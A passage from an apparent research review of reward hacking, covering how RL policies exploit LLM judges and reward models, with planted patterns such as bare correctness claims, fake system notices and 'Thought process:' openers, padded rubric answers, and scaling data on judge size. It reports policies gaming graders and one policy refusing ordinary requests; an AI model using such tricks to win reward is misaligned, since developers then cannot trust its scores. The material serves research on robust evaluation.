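The trained reasoning judge's advantage was less stable. Its policy peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the judge's rating of the policy kept rising. The untrained reasoning judge's policy was at 542 at step 460, but ten steps earlier it had trailed the trained judge's policy by 414 to 577. The fall from 803 is large enough to take seriously, but the final order is uncertain because the results swing this much between neighboring checkpoints.

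Policies trained against bare-verdict judges peaked higher than those trained against reasoning judges in seven of eight pairings of judge and policy sizes. Five of those leads stayed clearly above zero when the recorded matches were resampled. Policies lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of the run with bare-verdict judges, and 130 with reasoning judges. Larger policies peaked sooner against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. An 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, while two smaller policies were still near their peaks when the runs ended.

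As in mathematics, more training could make a judge more accurate but less useful. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but training against the 300-step judge produced a worse policy.

### Why the two studies disagree about reasoning

Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges produced higher gold scores, but *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found the opposite in most pairings. The two experiments differed in several ways.

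| | Liu and colleagues | *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General requests | Short stories |
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which gives bare verdicts |
| How reasoning judges learned | From the gold judge's written reasoning, then from rewards for accurate scores | From rewards for correct verdicts |
| What judges did | Scored one answer | Chose between two stories |
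| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Higher gold reward | Reasoning judges | Bare-verdict judges in seven of eight pairings |

How the reasoning judges were trained probably matters most. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on rewards alone, as the story researchers did, policies exploited them too. A judge rewarded only for its verdict can reach the right verdict through poor reasoning, and that reasoning may fail once the policy's writing changes. The story researchers suggest this as a possible cause but didn't test it. They couldn't have copied Liu and colleagues' method exactly, because the gold judge in the story study wrote no reasoning to learn from. They tried training a 4-billion-parameter judge on the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B, but it agreed with the gold judge on only 64.7% of pairs, and they used rewards instead.

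In both studies, the judges that worked the same way as the gold judge did better, as one would expect if judges of the same format share blind spots. The winners' outputs also raise doubts. Liu and colleagues' policy refused ordinary requests, and 94% of the best-rated stories from the policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter bare-verdict judge opened with the same line. When a larger Qwen3 model compared stories from policies trained against the two kinds of judge, it picked the bare-verdict side in 42 of 80 cases, which is no better than chance. Neither study therefore establishes which format gives readers better answers.

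The length of training could also contribute. The story policies wrote about 177,000 stories in 460 steps. Liu and colleagues' policies had written at least 700,000 answers by step 700, when their gold scores began to jump. The story runs may have ended before their policies found anything comparable.

### When the gold judge also wrote the labels

Both studies tested trained judges against a gold judge, the same model that had labeled their training data, which gives trained judges an advantage over untrained ones. The gold judge scores outputs highly when they exploit mistakes the trained judges learned from it, but not when they exploit an untrained judge's different mistakes.

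An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and the gold judge's error has a variance of 0.5. A trained judge's score is the gold judge's score plus a copying error. An untrained judge's error is unrelated to the gold judge's and has a variance of 1. All errors are independent and normally distributed, and each policy finds answers that score two standard deviations above average on its own judge's scale.

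| | Untrained judge | Trained judge, copying error 0.5 | Trained judge, copying error 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the judge's score | 2.83 | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| Gain in true quality | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| Gain in the gold judge's score | 1.41 | 2.12 | 1.90 |

In the middle column, the trained judge is no better than the untrained one, but its policy improves 50% more according to the gold judge's scores. In the last column, the trained judge is worse but still appears better. The same effect could explain part of the gap between 961 and 476, and part of the gap between Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned judges and their untrained Qwen3 model. The trained judge's advantage is smaller if the untrained judge shares some of the gold judge's errors, as is likely when both are Qwen3 models.

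The same bias makes Huang and colleagues' result against fine-tuning more convincing. GPT-4o chose the examples for R1-Distill-Verifier and supplied the gold reward, so any bias should have favored that verifier over the untrained model. Yet the verifier was exploited while the untrained model held up, which this bias can't explain. Tests with known answers confirmed the loss of accuracy. The difference between the two models' prompts is still a possible cause.

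## What decides which flaw a policy finds, and how soon?

Training reinforces a flaw only if the policy happens to write something that triggers it and the scorer rewards the result. A judge can therefore have serious flaws that the policy never exploits, as happened with the untrained verifier in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

Lyu and colleagues turned this idea into a prediction that developers can make before training. They multiply the policy's rate of producing a pattern by the judge's false-positive rate for it, and call the result exposure. Scaled to one training step, it is the expected number of rewarded answers that use the pattern:

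exposure = answers per step × share of answers using the pattern × false-positive rate

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step, 1.2% of them use a pattern, and the judge accepts the pattern 60% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.012 × 0.6, or about 1.8 rewarded answers per step. If the policy never writes the pattern, the exposure is zero, even if the judge would always accept it.

### Fourteen planted patterns

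The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, wrote the 14 patterns unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted them all would have given them a combined exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with strings such as "{", "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated these percentages among the patterns, so each pattern appeared once at each percentage. The policy's rate of writing a pattern therefore changed across the three versions while a judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same, so the experiment could test whether the rate of writing it matters.

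The researchers measured both rates before reinforcement learning began. They then ran 36 main runs of 300 steps each with seven judges. Four judges graded hard and easy problems in 24 runs, and the other three graded hard problems in nine. The remaining three runs were controls that used a policy without planted patterns.

Policies exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy wrote it. The first pattern exploited had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs, and was the one the policy wrote most often in two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither measure.

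Exposure also predicted the timing. The researchers fitted a line to the 12 onsets, which amounts to

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

A pattern with an exposure of 2 should take over at about step 138, and one with an exposure of 4 at about step 67. Doubling the exposure roughly halves the time this takes, as it would if the policy needed a fixed number of rewards to learn a pattern. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over within 300 steps.

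Six more runs set the two factors against each other. In each run, the researchers planted only two patterns, one that the policy wrote more often and one that the judge accepted more often, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one run from each of the three settings.

| Judge | Planted pattern | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Onset |
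|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim to have used "advanced algorithms" | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | None |

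In all six runs, the policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. Exploitation began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, but always within the range the researchers had recorded.

These results help explain why Huang and colleagues' untrained verifier was not exploited in their work. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against that verifier and its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the untrained one on 13%. Policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs on hard problems. They exploited the untrained one in a single run, the only one in which a pattern's exposure passed 1.92. The untrained verifier was therefore exploitable, but only by a policy that wrote the right pattern often enough. The two verifiers used different prompts, as they had in Huang and colleagues' work, so the prompts as well as the fine-tuning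 could explain the gap in false-positive rates.

### The first flaw and its successor

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploit better than the last one. In the run where the table lists "{", "Thought process:" had only a third as much exposure as "{" before training. It passed the threshold ten steps after "{" did and had replaced "{" by step 300.

The group average explains the change. Early on, the judge accepts few answers, so any pattern it accepts fairly often scores above average. Once "{" fills most of a group, the average approaches the 69% acceptance rate of "{" itself. Writing "{" then scores little above average, while "Thought process:", at 86%, still has a clear advantage. In all six runs where one pattern later replaced another, the replacement had the higher false-positive rate. The policy must also still be writing the replacement by then.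 In the first run in the table, the claim about theorems had the higher false-positive rate, but the policy had stopped writing it, so the original pattern remained dominant.

Patching one flaw delayed exploitation only briefly. The researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In the two runs where they blocked the original winner, another pattern took over, and exploitation began 10 and 20 steps later. Exposure correctly predicted the winning pattern in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the predicted pattern was the fake system notice, which had a false-positive rate of 30%. The judge already accepted 26% of ordinary answers, so writing the notice gained the policy almost nothing.

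### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 weren't exploited on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. The judges accepted the planted patterns equally often on both, so stricter judging on easy problems doesn't explain the difference.

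The difference comes from how GRPO turns scores into advantages. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, scoring them 1 and the rest 0. The mean is q, and the standard deviation, calculated as for a sample, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). The advantage of an accepted answer is therefore

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

On a hard problem, a trick may be the only accepted answer in its group of eight, which makes q 1/8 and the advantage 2.47. On an easy problem where the judge accepts six of the eight answers, q is 3/4 and the same trick's advantage is 0.54, less than a quarter as large. In the actual runs, exploitable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 65% of answers to easy ones, and the advantage was about 2.6 times as large on the hard ones.

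A trick that the judge sometimes rejects faces a further obstacle on easy problems. Its average advantage is roughly

(false-positive rate − q) / √( q(1 − q) )

With a false-positive rate of 60%, this average advantage is +1.0 when q is 0.2 and −0.1 when q is 0.65. On the easy problems, training would make the trick rarer, because an honest attempt is more likely to be accepted than the trick. The average advantage multiplied by the rate at which the policy produces the pattern separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it was lower for patterns on easy problems. The hard and easy sets also drew on different collections of problems in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

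Easy tasks don't give this protection when a flaw adds to the score of a good answer. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from the model-training host Prime Intellect, shows this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy that wrote short texts under rules such as "no commas". Part of the policy's reward secretly depended on including the word "silver". The company varied how it scored the stated rules.

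| Scoring of the stated rules | Score on the rules during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks only if every rule is met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Full marks if any rule is met | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

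When every text gets the same score on the rules, whether 0 or 1, only the hidden word distinguishes them, so it determines the advantages. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, a trick could earn at most what a correct answer earned, so a policy that could already solve the problem had no reason to use one. Their result therefore applies best to judges that give a yes-or-no verdict on correctness. A judge that grades essays from 1 to 10 can give a good essay extra points for boasting, and a policy could still exploit that flaw on easy prompts.

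Other training choices also affect how soon a policy exploits a flaw. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which small Qwen3 policies could cheat on coding tests. A policy that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its answers were cheats. Policies reached that point sooner when easy problems came first, possibly because this delayed the hard problems, which have few correct answers to compete with a cheat. Sampling more answers per problem also made them reach it sooner. If a policy cheats in 0.2% of answers, a group of 16 contains at least one cheat about 3% of the time, and a group of 64 about 12%.

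### How rare is too rare?

The main limit of Lyu and colleagues' evidence is that they planted the patterns. All three runs with planted patterns showed exploitation within 300 steps, but none of the three matching control runs did, even though they used the judge that was easiest to exploit. In the main runs, planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary training data would contain. The experiment therefore shows which available flaw a policy will exploit first, but not how often flaws become available without planting.

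The threshold of 1.92 is also specific to that setup. Prime Intellect rewarded stories about an ancient forest for containing a chosen word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories at first and reached half of them in 18 steps, while "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16%, or about 0.2 rewarded stories per step, and had reached 48% by step 100. A low starting frequency delayed exploitation in these runs but didn't prevent it. However, the learning rate was 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues, and the hidden word didn't have to compete with any stated rules.

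Rare patterns are also hard to measure in advance. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers for each audit, enough to find every pattern that could win within their 300 steps. A longer run could amplify a pattern that never appears in such a sample. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tries to estimate rarer exploits in coding by starting the model's reasoning with text that leads toward an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely that text was. Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000. Most of the first real exploits had followed ordinary reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so the method was sampling the wrong kind of reasoning. The project used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, but rare behavior is hard to sample in both.

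The starting rate also depends on the model, so one policy may exploit a judge's flaws even if another did not. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen models learned to exploit flawed coding tests very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for flaws.

### Flaws that accompany good answers

Many of a judge's biases concern features of a real answer, such as its tone, rather than lone brackets or empty openers that replace one. A policy can pick up these features while it is still improving. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) studies such biases in CHERRL, a training environment where the biases are known. A 27-billion-parameter judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, and a second copy of the judge adds 0.5 if it finds a chosen feature. Because the environment records the two parts separately, the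 researchers can see when a 4-billion-parameter policy starts to collect the bonus instead of improving.

They tested four features on two sets of tasks, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests instruction following. For each feature, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, comparing how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers. If 20 of 100 successful answers contain self-praise and 32 of 100 unsuccessful ones do, the odds are 20/80 and 32/68, and the ratio is 0.53. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups.

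| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Favored phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Favored words such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The researchers use "discoverability" to mean a bias's time to onset. Within each set of tasks, the policy found a bias sooner if the feature it favors appeared more often in good answers. When a feature appears in good answers, training on quality already reinforces it, and the bonus adds to that. When it appears mostly in poor answers, the bonus first has to make up for their lower scores.

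Six runs are a small sample, and the odds ratio can't be the whole explanation. The three-part format and the favored phrases on HealthBench had similar ratios, 0.86 and 0.91, but their onsets were 210 steps apart. Over the first 30 steps, the format had the higher ratio, 1.01 compared with 0.78. The ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. In two other runs, which rewarded a friendly tone on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench, the policy never found the bias, and the researchers suggest that it wrote these features too rarely. That explanation fits the idea of exposure, in which frequency sets how often the policy receives the bonus and the odds ratio affects how much the bonus is worth.

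A larger bonus also made the onset earlier. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for favored phrases on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70. For the three-part format, the onset moved only from step 316 to step 262.

Exploitability, the speed at which a bias spreads once the policy has found it, seems to depend more on how easily the policy can produce the feature. With the standard bonus, the favored phrases spread from 20% to 60% of high-scoring answers in 18 steps. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, regardless of the size of the bonus. When asked for each feature, the untrained policy produced the favored phrases every time but the format in only 66% of attempts.

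### What this implies for a distilled reward model

Neither Lyu and colleagues nor the CHERRL researchers trained a policy against a distilled reward model, so applying their results to one is an inference. Theory supports part of it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed policies optimized against a fixed learned reward with a KL penalty. For light optimization, the change in how often a behavior occurs is approximately

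change ≈ k · p(1 − p) · gap

Here k is the strength of optimization, p is the behavior's starting rate, and the gap is the average score of answers with the behavior minus the average score of answers without it. As with exposure, the behavior has to occur and the scorer has to favor it. The reward gap replaces the false-positive rate because a reward model gives a number instead of a verdict. In the simplest case, where the behavior adds a fixed amount to the score and is otherwise unrelated to it, optimization multiplies the odds of the behavior by e^(k · gap). If that factor is 148, a behavior that starts at 1% ends at 60%, and one that starts at 0.1% ends at 13%.

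The link with good answers probably matters even more for a distilled reward model, because it can create the flaw. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked the policy's answers, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time. But the reward model scored the one with "AI" higher in 77% of similar pairs, because the word had so often appeared in winning answers. The researchers then took two ordinary policies, in which the word had no special link to quality, and trained each against a new reward model fitted to the same preference data. By the best checkpoint, the share of answers containing the word had risen from 10% to 21% for one policy and from 11% to 15% for the other.

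A distilled reward model is therefore likely to overrate features that accompany good answers, such as length and reassuring phrases, which are the kind that CHERRL's policy found soonest. The initial policy already writes both, so it will probably start exploiting them early and gradually, while its answers are still improving. Easy prompts should give little protection, because the reward model can still raise the score of an answer that is already good.

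Errors on unfamiliar text should take longer to matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, wrong scores on sufficiently improbable answers barely affect training over a given period. Wrong scores also do little harm if they stay below the policy's average score, much as a trick fails when the judge accepts it less often than ordinary answers. A reward model's worst errors may be on text that the initial policy almost never writes, and would matter only as training made that text more common.

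The same reasoning suggests that a policy could train for a long time without exploiting a prompted judge's tendency to reward empty openers, and then quickly come to rely on it, as happened in Zhao and colleagues' run. It doesn't imply that prompted judges generally take longer to exploit, because some of their biases also concern features that are common in good answers.

Predicting how a particular reward model will perform is still difficult. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each and tested which measures of a reward model's accuracy best predicted the gain in gold reward. Ignoring errors that fell below the policy's average score usually improved the prediction. Giving more weight to errors on answers the policy was likely to write, the closest equivalent to exposure, didn't consistently help. Even the best measures had correlations below 0.4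 with the gain.

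## Do larger or more capable judges resist exploitation?

A judge that makes fewer mistakes gives a policy less to exploit, so a larger judge may be safer. The evidence is strongest that policies exploit larger judges less deeply in the end, although this holds mainly within one model family. Policies also tend to take longer to exploit larger judges, as they did with Gao and colleagues' reward models and Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges, but the delay varies a lot. No experiment shows that judges above some size can't be exploited. Even the strongest judges that researchers have trained policies against gave credit for work that didn't deserve it.

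### Judges of different sizes on the same math problems

Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, using eight prompted judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge read the problem and the solution but no reference answer, then answered yes or no without reasoning first. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favored yes. Wang set the acceptance threshold so that every judge accepted 80% of right answers before training.

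The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of test problems at the start. Onset is the step at which the fooled fraction reached 0.3.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Onset step | Plateau | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
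| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 99% | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 89% | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |

In each family, the larger judge had a later onset and a lower plateau. Most of the delays were only a few steps, and the difference in onset between the two smallest Qwen judges could be chance. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's onset was almost three times as late as the 3-billion-parameter judge's, and its plateau was less than half as high.

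Across model families, a judge's size is a poor predictor of its resistance to exploitation. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge was exploited as early as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and to a slightly greater degree. Among the three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the plateau ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

A better predictor was how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training. Wang measured this with the AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, a higher AUC tended to go with a lower plateau (rank correlation −0.69). But with the smaller policy, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC, 0.844 and 0.842, and plateaus of 0.82 and 0.67.

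The best judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, prevented damage but didn't improve the policies much. The smaller policy's accuracy was still 33% after 150 steps with this judge. The judge may not be the reason, because this policy made no clear progress when Wang rewarded it for correct answers either. The larger policy is a better test because rewards for correct answers raised its accuracy by about five percentage points. With the judge, its accuracy ended at 61%, where it had started.

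### Errors that larger judges still miss

In one case, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a wrong solution to a problem about three people drawing pictures. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then wrote that 5, 8 and 28 add up to 31 instead of 41. The last sum was the only error, and the solution read like a correct one.

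Wang read 220 accepted answers and found that 127 first went wrong through bad planning of the calculation and 54 through arithmetic slips. Slips were about as common among the answers accepted by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge (9 of 40) as among those accepted by the 1.5-billion-parameter one (10 of 40). The larger judge seems to have made fewer mistakes of the same kinds, rather than missing only subtler errors.

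Wrong answers that a policy learns from a small judge can also fool larger ones. Zhou showed the wrong answers of the self-trained policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to larger Qwen3 judges and to judges from other families. The 8-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate rose from 59% to 83%, and the 14-billion-parameter judge's rose from 57% to 77%. The larger judges caught more errors than the original judge, which accepted 91% by the end, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers. A developer who trains with a small judge and checks the results with a larger one from the same family could therefore miss much of the exploitation.

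### Does the judge's lead over the policy set the pace?

A larger judge might resist exploitation because it is good at judging, or because it is more capable than the policy it grades. In the first case, a developer can keep using the same judge as policies improve, but in the second, the judge has to improve too.

Wang compared the two explanations by pairing different judges with different policies. The judge's lead, or gap, combines its AUC with the policy's accuracy before training:

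gap = log( AUC / (1 − AUC) ) − log( accuracy / (1 − accuracy) )

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, the AUC is 0.844 and the accuracy is 0.33, so the gap is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. Before running the 3-billion-parameter judge, Wang chose two comparisons in which the weaker judge had the larger lead.

| Comparison | Policy | Qwen judge | Gap | Onset at 0.3 | Onset at 0.5 | Plateau |
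|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | Step 17 | Step 26 | 0.82 |
| | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | Step 45 | Step 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | Step 14 | Step 19 | 0.98 |
| | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | Step 23 | Step 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger capability lead over its policy was exploited sooner and more severely. If the size of that lead determined how quickly a judge is exploited, this judge should have lasted at least as long as the other. The order is the same in the first comparison when optimization is measured by KL divergence, with the weaker judge reaching the 0.3 threshold at 5 to 7 nats and the stronger one at 14 to 16.

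These comparisons favor the judge's own skill over the gap, but they are inconclusive. For any one policy, the gap is a rescaled AUC minus a constant, so both measures rank the judges in the same order. Only the difference between the two policies can distinguish the measures. Over all 12 pairings, onset had a rank correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, but the uncertainty interval for the difference between these correlations ran from 0.00 to 0.91.

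Almost every judge was also at least as large as its policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are weaker than the models they grade. The one exception was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that graded the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. It was exploited at about the same step as a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge (18 versus 17). However, it could solve almost as many of the problems as the policy, so it wasn't much weaker. Kenton and colleagues did use a weaker judge, and found that weakening it further sped up exploitation. That fits both explanations, because a weaker judge is less skilled and also further behind the policy.

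Zhou's results suggest that the judge's lead over the policy could still matter. The judge was a fixed copy of the model that the policy started from, so the two were always the same size. Increasing the size of both gave no protection. After self-training, the share of the policy's wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 89% at 4 billion parameters, from 44% to 93% at 8 billion and from 60% to 89% at 14 billion. These figures come from 128 test questions, and the policies had to answer with little written reasoning, which kept their accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept.

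### A wider range of sizes on short stories

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* covers a wider range of judge sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with a 4-billion-parameter policy throughout. The judges were fine-tuned on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge.

With judges that gave bare verdicts, the policy's peak Elo rating was 1,488 for a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 for an 8-billion-parameter one and 1,719 for a 14-billion-parameter one. These ratings come from a larger pool of policies than the peak of 961 in the researchers' comparison of trained and untrained judges, so the two sets of ratings aren't comparable. The 231-point gap between the largest and smallest judges means that the gold judge would prefer stories from the policy trained with the largest judge about 79% of the time. A line fitted to the results for all sizes rises by roughly 145 points for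 each doubling of the judge's size, so making the judge larger than the policy still helped.

The trend was less regular for judges that reasoned before judging. The policy peaked at 1,507 with the 8-billion-parameter judge and at 1,451 with the 14-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the reversal may be chance, but a larger judge can't be relied on to produce a higher peak, even within one family and training recipe.

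The experiment shows how much a policy gained with each judge, but not how long the larger judges would have resisted exploitation. The runs lasted about 460 steps, and the policies trained with the three bare-verdict judges peaked at steps 420, 460 and 430. If exploitation would have lowered these policies' ratings later, the runs ended too early to show it.

The benefit of size may also look larger than it is, because the labels came from the gold judge and a larger model can copy that judge's mistakes more exactly. The researchers ran a check with a different judge, but they compared bare verdicts with reasoning, not models of different sizes, so the check doesn't rule this out.

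### A weak and a strong judge for medical answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) compares judges by capability instead of parameter count. Researchers at Scale AI, a data-labeling company, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, as the judge in some runs and the stronger gpt-oss-120b in others. Three frontier models from different developers served as a reference panel and did not influence training.

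Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last check, and asked how many of these the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If the judge starts to credit ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members say that the answer fails four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as wrong only when all three members agree that the answer fails the criterion.

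| | GPT-4o-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Medical: agreement with the panel before training | 83% | 92% |
| Medical: exploitation rate | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science: agreement with the panel before training | 76% | 92% |
| Science: exploitation rate | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The judges' static accuracy on medical questions differed by nine percentage points, but their exploitation rates differed by more than 40 points by the end of training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel rejected most of the work that the policy newly got credit for late in training. With gpt-oss-120b, the exploitation rate showed no upward trend, but about one in six new credits on medical questions was still undeserved.

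Results on HealthBench match the panel's verdicts. The policy started at 21.4%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450. Each combination of judge and subject had only one run, but the same pattern appeared in both subjects.

Among the other judges the researchers considered, larger models weren't always more capable. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss agreed with the panel on 90% of medical criteria, almost as often as the version six times its size. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model agreed on only 62%, because it gave undeserved credit on 37% of all criteria.

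The researchers also repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies wrote better answers by the panel's standards, but in all three runs the exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. More capable policies didn't exploit the judge noticeably more, which supports the view that the judge's own skill matters more than its lead over the policy. Gao and colleagues' finding that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL also supports this view.

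### Three kinds of grading error

The researchers collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four main runs and had a language model sort them by what the judge had failed to check. One criterion in their rubrics requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Error | Share of cases | An answer that would wrongly get credit |
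|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | It says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, but never mentions dilution |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | It says that blood tests look different in pregnancy, and the judge fills in the reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | It discusses anemia in pregnancy in general terms |

A policy can exploit all three by writing more on the right topics without getting the details right. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both judges and changed little during training. As in Wang's experiment, the stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but fewer of them. The mix could look similar partly because one model sorted every case into a short list of categories.

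### When the rubric is the weak point

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. The researchers tested this by showing the three panel models answers from the untrained policy beside answers from the policy trained on medical questions with gpt-oss-120b. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it.

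The ratings without the rubric help explain the reversal.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. It met more of the criteria that reward content but also contained more false claims. An accurate judge cannot deduct points for padding if no criterion covers it.

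A better judge still reduced the loss. On medical questions, the overall rating without the rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Part of the remaining loss may come from the rating instructions, which scored conciseness among other qualities and told the models to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. Readers who care more about completeness might prefer the trained policy, but such preferences are less likely to explain the drop in factual correctness.

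### Can a judge be too capable?

Zhao and colleagues found a case in which larger judges did worse. They tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 model on their ten near-empty answers, such as "Solution" or a single colon. Every prompt also included the correct answer.

| Size of Qwen2.5 judge | Near-empty answers accepted | Agreement with people on real attempts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Lowest rate of all | 0.10 |
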